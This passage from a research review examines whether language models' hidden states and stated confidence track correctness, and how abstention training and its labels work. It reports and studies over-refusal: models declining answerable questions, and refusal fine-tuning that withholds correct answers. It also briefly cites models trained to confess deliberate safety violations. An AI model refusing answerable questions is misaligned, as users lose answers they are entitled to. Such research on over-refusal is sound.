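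Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% under low-confidence steering and 53.7% under high-confidence steering. By these figures, about half of the extra answers Gemma gave under high-confidence steering, compared with low-confidence steering, were right. The vector therefore changed how often Gemma answered but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

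It is less certain what the vector represents. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, and a model that picks its most probable option abstains exactly when the margin is negative. A vector built from high and low margins could therefore change how often the model abstains by changing the probability of the fifth option, even if it does not represent confidence in an answer. The two groups differed more in answer confidence (0.64 and 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 and 0.27), so the vector probably reflects both. Kumaran and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a steering vector should come from the setting where researchers apply it.

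The same problem affects their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But they read the model's choice from those same probabilities, so the first share was almost certain to be large. A cleaner test would derive the steering vector from prompts that never mention abstention, as a later experiment did.

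### Stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness

The confidence ratings from phase 1 also helped predict abstention. In all four models, stated confidence and token-level confidence each improved the predictions when the other was already accounted for, and the correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was the weaker predictor of whether an answer was right. The models gave their ratings in a separate prompt, so the ratings could not have caused the later decisions about whether to abstain. The ratings and the decisions must both partly reflect something that the token probabilities leave out.

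Kumaran (2026), one of the researchers, followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without telling them that a further decision would follow. He then showed each model its answer and asked whether to submit it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Four models answered directly: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched off. The others reasoned first: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on. The questions ranged from SimpleQA to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with free-form answers.

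For each confidence score, Kumaran compared two AUROCs on the same answers:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The difference (Δ) averaged 0.16 for stated confidence, across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, and was close to zero for token-level confidence. Among the models that answered directly, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token-level confidence. The pattern for stated confidence held in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16.

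This gap alone does not show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below 60%, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, regardless of how well it tracked correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of each score that was linearly predictable from the other and tested what remained. These are the median AUROCs for the models that answered directly, using the ten-step ratings.

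| Score | Predicting abstention | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with token-level confidence removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token-level confidence, with stated confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of stated confidence predicted whether the model would submit an answer but not whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit, reasoning that if it were a noisy estimate of correctness, only noise would remain, which should predict neither outcome. That follows only if the noise affects the rating alone. Suppose a model forms an estimate *s* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is good evidence about correctness and *e* is an error, then uses *s* both to rate its confidence and to decide whether to abstain. Removing *t* leaves *e*, which predicts abstention but not correctness, as in the table. So a genuine but noisy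 estimate of correctness, used for both the rating and the decision, would produce the same pattern as a readiness to commit. The difference hardly matters to a user, because under either explanation a high rating is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

The hidden states show a similar imbalance. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden state immediately after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstention. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the abstention probe reached 0.68. Most of the signal therefore appeared once the model had an answer to evaluate.

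Kumaran also built steering vectors from these same states, which came from prompts with no option to abstain, and so avoided the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment. One vector contrasted answers with high and low stated confidence, and another contrasted high and low token-level confidence. He removed from each vector its component along the other. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence still made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The vector for token-level confidence also changed the abstention rate. This is better evidence that confidence signals influence abstention, though it comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar to separate.

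### Readable signals that do not govern the output

In other experiments, a signal is easy to read but has little influence on the model's output. One informal experiment, published as a forum post, tested Llama 3.1 8B on the SelfAware questions, of which 2,338 have answers and 1,031 do not. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt separated the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind). Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and, by the post's counts, on 641 (about 27%) of the answerable ones, so its abstentions had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer.

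The result is striking but should be interpreted cautiously. The answerable questions came from existing trivia sets and the unanswerable ones did not, so the probe could have separated them by style or subject. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical or hypothetical, and discussing one thoughtfully instead of abstaining is not necessarily a mistake. A 3-billion-parameter model judged whether each response was an abstention, and only 15 responses were checked by hand. The experiment did not include steering, so it cannot show whether the model uses the signal. SelfAware also does not test whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

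Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, asked whether a model learns to admit ignorance simply by learning to predict text. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early 20th century, and gave it no training in answering questions or following instructions. Their measure of familiarity was perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less probable to the model:

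$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The study used 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that added an invented action to a real event. In one of these mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, which really happened, and then presents "the art of flying", which is invented. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed prompts.

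The model's use of phrases such as "I do not know" did not follow this pattern. These phrases appeared in 8.3% of its responses to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the training texts, where officials say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. They call the difference between the two rates only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. Over those snapshots, the perplexity gap between real and invented events grew, but expressions of doubt on unfamiliar questions showed no upward trend.

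The experiment usefully demonstrates that expressions of ignorance can be a habit of style, but it is weaker evidence that the model has self-knowledge it suppresses. Perplexity is calculated from output probabilities, so the experiment does not directly measure hidden states, and text about a poet presenting the art of flying would have high perplexity even for a model that had learned only which words tend to go together. Seven English and Japanese models also failed to express uncertainty, but the largest had about 1.6 billion parameters, and the two smallest Japanese models did not assign higher perplexity to invented history. Chen and colleagues argue that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they did not test whether such training would teach their model to express uncertainty when perplexity is high.

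### Entity recognition and chat training

Earlier work on larger models had suggested that chat training can make such a connection. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, few of them active at once. Some features responded to the names of people, films, songs and cities that the model could recall facts about, and others responded to unfamiliar names. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions about famous entities, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about entities that did not exist.

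The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, before any chat training, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues inferred that chat training had repurposed an existing mechanism. The inference is reasonable, though the base model must have used the features for something else, since it had not yet learned to refuse as an assistant does. The researchers found that the features for unknown entities disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This is one possible role for the features in the base model.

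Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features for declining to answer were active by default when a user asked the assistant a question, and features for familiar entities suppressed them. This would explain a common error in which a model recognises a name and so answers, without knowing the fact the user wants. Entity recognition is therefore a crude basis for abstention. It can stop a model from describing a singer who does not exist, but it doesn't indicate whether the model knows a real singer's record label.

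### Abstention triggered by an extra option

Chat training may tie abstention to features of the prompt as well as to a signal of ignorance. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on one of the two question sets fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding the same option to ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only about one point.

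The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose it nearly as often, with abstention rates changing by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention and that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. But one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A model given "True", "False" and an odd word may reasonably infer that the odd word stands for uncertainty, so the experiment does not show that the option's meaning is irrelevant.

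To find out whether the models could have answered, the researchers removed the option and asked the same questions again. Accuracy was 66.1%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share α of these questions and guesses on the rest, then

$$0.661 = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = 2(0.661) - 1 \approx 0.32$$

By this estimate, the models could have worked out the answer in about a third of their abstentions and would have had to guess in the other two thirds. This over-refusal is substantial and similar in kind to what researchers found when they recovered correct answers by blocking "unsure". Abstention was still related to ignorance, since the models chose "Unknown" more often when a problem needed more steps, and chose it for 85.1% of the questions to which it was the correct answer. Overall, offering the option led to about 20 fewer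 correct answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

Another difficulty is that "Unknown" in these datasets is a claim about the problem, namely that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may choose "Unknown" because it has concluded that no proof exists. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their abstentions, the models attributed them to the question rather than to their own limits at least 94.6% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a failure of introspection, but we would also expect it if the models had simply answered a logic question incorrectly. This ambiguity is less likely with a factual question, such as who won an award in 2010, because "I don't know" can hardly be mistaken for a claim about the award.

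To find the cause, the researchers examined versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from different stages of training. They measured the probability of "Unknown" at every layer by applying the model's output layer to the hidden states, a method called the logit lens. Offering "Unknown" as an option raised its log-probability over the last eight layers by an average of 4.7 in the base model and 13.9 after supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. The rise was only 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Part of the effect therefore predates instruction tuning, perhaps because any word becomes more probable when the prompt lists it as an option. The researchers did not report the same measurement for an irrelevant word, which would show how much of the rise is due to copying.

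Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mixes up two reasons for abstaining by using the same target response for questions that have no answer and questions that are too hard for the model. A model trained this way could learn to choose "Unknown" whenever that option appears and the problem is not trivial. They did not inspect or change the training examples to test this, but their comparison of Gemma 4 models suggests that the effect depends on size. Instruction tuning raised abstention on answerable questions in the two smallest versions, where each extra point of accuracy came with roughly one extra point of needless abstention on the harder question set. In the 26-billion and 31-billion-parameter versions, tuning still improved accuracy, but the difference in abstention between the base and tuned models almost disappeared.

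## Evidence against: what hidden states fail to distinguish

A correctness probe may detect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject of the question, rather than whether its answer is true. If the hidden states showed only that, the probe would still look accurate on most test sets, but it would fail on errors the model makes while using what it has learned.

### Errors that resemble recall

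*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of hallucination. In an associated hallucination, the model applies a real association to the wrong question. For example, it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned that Obama is connected to Chicago. In an unassociated hallucination, such as placing the birth of the little-known Brenda Johnston in "Portland", the model may have learned nothing about the person.

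They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata into unfinished sentences and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens, so that the rest of the sentence received no information about the person named. They then compared the output probabilities before and after, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

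KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if blocking the subject changes nothing. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Some correct answers must fall below their own average, so the unassociated group may include errors that also rely on the subject to some extent.

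At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the hidden states within each group were nearly alike in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 of Llama, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. Information about a particular subject pushes the states apart, and without it they stay close to what prompts with the same template share. Sorting the errors by attention accounts for some of this difference. However, altering the hidden states directly, at the subject or at the last token, also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations.

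The final version of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, using AUROCs averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe, subject tokens | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
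| Probe, attention to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The method in the last row uses only monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, with no data from the model. It does nearly as well as the probes on unassociated hallucinations. Much of the probes' performance could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 5% were correct. Among the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of all Llama's errors but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about most.

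In 2025, Cheang and colleagues concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states". In the version published in the Findings of ACL 2026, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they instead claimed that hidden states mainly reflect recall. This milder claim fits the results better. An AUROC of 0.69 is too low to rely on but well above chance, and the answer's probability provided no useful signal for the same errors. The best probe also used only the final layer, whereas Xi and colleagues found the strongest signal in their models about 60% to 65% of the way through the network. An earlier layer might have separated the associated hallucinations somewhat better.

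### How refusal training generalises to each kind of error

These similarities in the hidden states also affect what a model learns when developers train it to refuse. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, each paired with one of ten stock refusals, and on 1,000 questions paired with the model's original correct answers. In tests on 200 new questions of each kind, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not make the model more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations than questions it had answered correctly.

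If these rates held for all 12,293 questions, refusal training would raise the share of the model's answers that are correct from 29% to 51%, but the model would also refuse about 30% of the questions it had answered correctly. Total errors would fall, while the share of them that are associated hallucinations would rise from 16% to 43%, which a developer tracking only the total would miss.

Training on associated hallucinations worked poorly even for errors of the same kind. The model refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. The researchers attribute this to the hidden states behind associated hallucinations, which differ from subject to subject. The states behind unassociated hallucinations cluster together, so one pattern covers many of them. The researchers did not test whether many more training examples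 would help.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Xi and colleagues found a related limit in the probes that did well in their calibration tests. An ordinary AUROC pools the answers to all questions. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to all ten sampled answers to an easy question, nine of them right, and 0.1 to all ten answers to a hard question, one of them right. Of the 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 81, the same in 18 and lower in one, so the probe's AUROC is 0.90. But the probe can't help choose among the answers to either question, because it gives them all the same score.

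Within-question AUROC, like the K measure in *Inside-Out*, compares only answers to the same question, but it counts every sample separately and treats a tie as half. It can be computed only for questions with both correct and incorrect samples. Same-question comparisons hardly affect the ordinary AUROC because they make up so few of its pairs. Qwen's 10,000 TriviaQA responses included about 7,290 correct and 2,710 incorrect ones, which form nearly 20 million pairs. The 266 questions with both kinds of response contribute at most 25 pairs each, or at most 6,650 in total.

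| Benchmark (Qwen3-14B) | Probe, ordinary | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question | Stated confidence, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| All four | | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |

For Ministral, the probe scored 0.637 within questions across all four sets, while answer frequency (how many of the samples give the same answer) scored 0.669. This explains why choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

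Xi and colleagues conclude that their probe mainly detects which questions a model can answer, and only weakly detects which of its answers is right. The probe is still useful for deciding when a model should abstain, but the result is evidence against the stronger claim that hidden states clearly distinguish the true answer from a model's other guesses.

Servedio and colleagues instead controlled for difficulty by selecting questions that were about equally hard. They asked Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, each TriviaQA question ten times and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. They reasoned that a model's hidden states can reflect whether a statement is true only if the model knows something about the fact in question. They then trained a small neural network, of the kind Azaria and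 Mitchell had used, on questions from all but one of the quiz websites behind TriviaQA and tested it on questions from the remaining site.

Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 59% for Llama 2, depending on the layer, and from 56% to 58% for OPT. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Adjusting the classification threshold did not significantly improve accuracy, and tests on two other question sets gave similar results.

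The same design had worked much better on Azaria and Mitchell's ready-made statements. When Servedio and colleagues repeated that experiment, accuracy was 83% for Llama 2 and 71% for OPT. To test how much of this accuracy depended on implausible falsehoods, they wrote new false statements whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true version. The best average accuracy on these statements was 77% for Llama 2 and 65% for OPT. Implausible falsehoods therefore account for only part of the decline, and the rest appeared when the probes had to judge sentences the models had written themselves.

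Servedio and colleagues report accuracy, which is not directly comparable with AUROC. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the two groups are the same size, the best possible accuracy *a* and the AUROC are related by

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\bigl(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(a)\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 59.4%, the best average for Llama 2, then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. That is close to the 0.650 and 0.637 that Xi and colleagues found with much newer models.

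### Why the ranking experiments found more

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, but their probe ranked answers better than any score they computed from the output. The results differ partly because the studies chose candidate answers differently. Gekhman and colleagues ranked hundreds of distinct answers per question, drawn from 1,000 samples, and counted every wrong answer equally, including many rare guesses that should be easy to reject. Xi and colleagues drew only ten samples at a lower temperature, so their wrong answers were mostly ones the model was more likely to generate. *Inside-Out* also added the reference answer when the model had not generated it, whereas Xi and colleagues had to leave out questions with no correct sample.

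The training data also differed. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on paired right and wrong answers, while Xi and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary responses, so Xi's probe could do well by recognising hard questions. A probe trained on pairs might have a higher within-question AUROC on the same models.

But training data can't be the whole explanation, because Servedio and colleagues also trained their probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions and still got less than 60% accuracy. Their models were older and weaker than those in *Inside-Out*. They also define their dataset as a list of answers and verdicts, without the questions, so the probe may have had to judge each sentence out of context. Either difference could have lowered the score.

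The two studies also used hidden states from different points in the text. In *Inside-Out*, the models answered directly, and the probe used the state after the candidate answer. Xi and colleagues studied reasoning models and used the state after the reasoning but before the final answer. By that point, each sample usually contains an argument for its own answer, right or wrong, and the state may reflect the strength of that argument.

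The results are closer than the main reported figures suggest. In *Inside-Out*, choosing by probe score was only 1.7 points more accurate than choosing the most frequent sample, while Xi and colleagues found almost no difference. Hidden states appear to contain some information about which answer is right, but less when the wrong answer is a close rival. A more direct test would be to train a probe on pairs of answers and check whether it ranks "Honolulu" above "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. None of these studies ran such a test on associated hallucinations.

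### The cost of imperfect discrimination

Yona and colleagues extend this doubt from probes to confidence scores in general. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and have improved little at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that models may lack the information to fully separate their correct answers from their errors. They call this the discrimination gap, which better calibration would not close.

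Their estimate that AUROCs usually fall between 0.70 and 0.85 comes from published measurements. In one study they cite, a score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and a third found 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies written by GPT-4o mini.

The costs of abstention are simulated. Yona and colleagues generated 25,000 imaginary answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for correct answers from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans towards high values, and scores for wrong answers from a Beta(1.0, 1.3) distribution, which leans towards low ones. The overlap gives an AUROC of 0.71. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining cost came from the overlap. If the model declines every question with an original score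 below *t*, the error rate and the share of correct answers lost are

$$\text{error}(t) = 0.25\,(1-t)^{1.3}, \qquad \text{lost}(t) = t^{1.8}$$

An error rate of 5% requires a threshold of about 0.71, which by these formulas discards 54% of correct answers. Yona and colleagues report 52% from their random draws.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers would still be wrong. By the same formulas, reducing that 12% to 5% would require discarding about 97% of the correct answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on how the assumed distributions behave near their upper ends, so it is not a prediction for real models.

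The loss of about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 is also hypothetical, and Yona and colleagues specify the distributions only for the 0.71 case. AUROC alone does not determine how many correct answers are lost. Suppose a score identifies 42% of errors perfectly but can't distinguish the other 58% from correct answers. Its AUROC is again 0.71 (0.42 plus half of 0.58). Discarding the identifiable errors would reduce the error rate from 25% to 14.5% without losing any correct answers, but reducing it further to 5% would discard about 66% of them. Cheang and colleagues found a less extreme version of this, in which unassociated hallucinations were easy to detect and associated ones were not.

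The size of the gap also varies with the questions. A negligible loss requires an AUROC of 0.95, which Yona and colleagues describe as far above any method reported for knowledge-intensive tasks. Xi and colleagues' probe nearly reached this on TriviaQA, with 0.948. TriviaQA contains many questions that Qwen nearly always gets right and others that it nearly always gets wrong, and these are easier to separate. The same probe reached only 0.705 on SimpleQA-Verified, which asks about rarer facts and is closer to the case that concerns Yona and colleagues.

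Yona and colleagues find the expected trade-off in leading models' results on SimpleQA-Verified. Most models answer nearly everything and make many errors. Those that abstain more lose many correct answers, and none combines high accuracy with few errors. This is consistent with a limit on what models can distinguish, but it could also reflect training that rewards answering. Yona and colleagues note that developers are often unwilling to give up correct answers.

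Yona and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained to confess to deliberate safety violations did not learn to confess to hallucinations. They infer that a model can't report an error it does not represent internally. But a training method can also fail to use information that is present, as when a probe detects a signal that has little effect on the model's output.

One objection to this argument is that researchers may not have found the best probes yet. Yona and colleagues answer that success would require a universal representation of truth covering even the rarest facts, which they doubt exists. But a developer only needs a signal that works for the kinds of question users ask, and several specialised probes could provide that. A more powerful probe may not help much, since Xi and colleagues found that a small neural network was not consistently better than their linear probe.

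### Confident errors

Errors that a model repeats with confidence are the hardest to catch. Xi and colleagues tested Qwen on MMLU, asking each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's confidence averaged 0.67, and the other confidence scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.89.

The probe could still be well calibrated. If it gives many answers a confidence of 0.67, a third of them should be wrong, and Xi and colleagues looked only at wrong answers. But a threshold high enough to reject these errors would also reject the correct answers with similar scores.

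Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree is unlikely to help either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that methods of this kind also struggled to separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. In both groups, the model concentrated its probability on a few possible answers, whereas it spread its probability more widely when it lacked knowledge of the subject.

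Yona and colleagues would rather have models express uncertainty than withhold every doubtful answer, but they accept that this does not prevent errors made with real confidence. They call these errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can correct them. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, which does not depend on the model being uncertain.

### Probes on new kinds of question

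Yona and colleagues also count the poor generalisation of truth probes as evidence for the discrimination gap. How much it supports their case depends on whether the probes lose their ability to rank answers or only their calibration. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the TriviaQA probe of Xi and colleagues lost its calibration (ECE 0.398, compared with 0.045 for Qwen's stated confidence) but still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864, compared with 0.638).

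Qwen solved about 94% of these problems, but the probe's average estimate was only about 0.55 if all its calibration errors were underestimates. If the model declined every problem with an estimate below a fixed threshold, it would decline many it could solve. But a modest number of labelled mathematics problems could correct the scale of the estimates, so this failure does not show that the hidden states lack the information.

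A loss of ranking is more serious, and Orgad and colleagues found it when they moved probes between dissimilar tasks. The information may still be present in a different direction in the hidden states, where a probe trained on the new task could find it, but developers would then have to collect labels for every domain. This explanation fits the results of Servedio and colleagues less well, because they trained and tested their probes on the same kind of trivia answers and still found accuracy only slightly above chance.

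## How abstention labels go wrong when knowledge and output differ

Most developers label training questions for abstention by asking the model each question and grading its reply. Some of these labels will be wrong, because a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored or correctly guess an answer it doesn't know. Fine-tuning on the wrong labels can teach the model to withhold answers it could have given, or to keep guessing.

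### The R-Tuning recipe

The usual procedure goes back to *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran a model once on every question in a training set. They put a question in the "certain" set if the response matched the reference answer and in the "uncertain" set if it didn't. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning, which supplies a correct answer to every question, teaches a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

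Their main method kept the correct answer to every question and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A variant in the appendix replaced the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is not known". Later work mostly took up the variant. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which describes R-Tuning as broadly adopted, presents it as finding the questions a model gets wrong and assigning them a target such as "I don't know". For a question *q* with reference answer *a*\* and model answer *â*, the training target is then

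$$t(q) = \begin{cases} a^{*} & \text{if } \hat{a} \text{ matches } a^{*} \\ \text{“I don't know”} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

### Four kinds of question

In an invented example of 1,000 training questions, the model knows the answers to 600 internally but answers 150 of those wrongly. It doesn't know the answers to the other 400 but guesses 20 of them correctly.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Total |
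|---|---|---|---|
| Known internally | 450, labelled "answer" | 150, labelled "I don't know" | 600 |
| Not known internally | 20, labelled "answer" | 380, labelled "I don't know" | 400 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

The recipe yields 530 "I don't know" labels, of which 150 (28%) are on questions the model knows. These encourage over-refusal. Of the 470 "answer" labels, 20 (4%) are on lucky guesses, which encourage guessing.

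The totals in the "known" row depend on what counts as knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, the three models answered 21.2% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, so the recipe would label the other 78.8% "I don't know". If a model counts as knowing any answer it produces at least once in 1,000 samples, it knows 44.3% of the answers, and about 29% of the "I don't know" labels are wrong. If it counts as knowing an answer when the probe ranks it first, it knows 32.0%, and at least 14% of the labels are wrong. If knowing requires reliable recall, few of the labels are wrong.

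Even a small share of labels can affect behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the responses in 2.5% of a fine-tuning dataset, choosing the examples they expected to have the most influence. Four open models abstained more on unanswerable questions when the new responses were abstentions, and less when they were answers. Making the same changes to random examples had a much smaller effect. Mislabelled questions are not chosen for their influence, so the 20 lucky guesses might matter less than their number suggests.

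### Where the wrong labels come from

Lucky guesses are most common when a question has few possible answers. One of the datasets in *R-Tuning* was MMLU, whose questions have four options. LLaMA 7B got 26.8% of the test questions right before training, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 2% of the answers, and about nine in ten of its correct responses were guesses. The training questions came from the same subjects, so most of its "certain" set was probably guesses too. The set still contained some useful information, since after training with the replacement variant, the model attempted only 9.6% of the test questions but got 46% of those right.

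Other errors come from the form of an answer. Zhang and colleagues counted an open-ended answer as correct only if its first few tokens contained the reference, so a right answer that followed a long preamble or used different wording would be marked wrong. Exact string matching missed most of the correct answers in *Inside-Out*.

A language model judging answers can recognise synonyms, but it still depends on the reference answer. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) had two models judge the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was between 0.91 and 0.96 on three datasets but 0.83 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Some SciQ questions have several valid answers, but the dataset lists only one. Both judges may reject the same valid answer because it isn't listed, so high agreement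 can't rule out this kind of error.

The label also depends on how the developer tests the model. If the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a single sample has a 30% chance of producing an "I don't know" label. Calderon and colleagues found that a model may also recall a fact in one direction but not in reverse, or only when it can reason first. If a developer collects labels with reasoning off and then deploys the model with reasoning on, the labels can mark facts as unknown that the deployed model can recall.

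### Similar hidden states with opposite labels

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data and proposes a method called CRaFT to reduce them. One, called a static conflict, occurs when two questions produce similar hidden states but have opposite labels. Training then pushes the model to answer one question and decline the other, but if the model can barely tell them apart, it may learn to decline both.

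To measure these conflicts, the researchers took the last-layer hidden state *r* for each question. For every "I don't know" question *i*, they found the most similar "answer" question *j* and checked whether the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold τ:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{idk}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{idk}}} \mathbb{1}\Bigl[\max_{j \in D_{\text{answer}}} \cos(r_i, r_j) > \tau\Bigr]$$

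They found many conflicts across several models and datasets at a threshold of 0.97. The conflict rate fell when they selected questions by certainty as well as correctness. For open-ended questions, they defined certainty as the average similarity in meaning between ten sampled answers. They kept the "answer" questions with the highest certainty and the "I don't know" questions with the lowest. This removes many confident mistakes from the training data.

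The model may be able to distinguish the questions even when the conflict rate is high. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 differ by about a quarter of that length, which may be enough for a probe to separate them. The rate also tends to rise with the number of "answer" questions, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match.

A small change in the final hidden state can change which token is most probable, and therefore whether a greedy answer is right, so nearly identical questions can get opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, but they argue that the probability of the correct answer can itself jump while certainty changes smoothly. In fact, both are smooth functions of the final hidden state.

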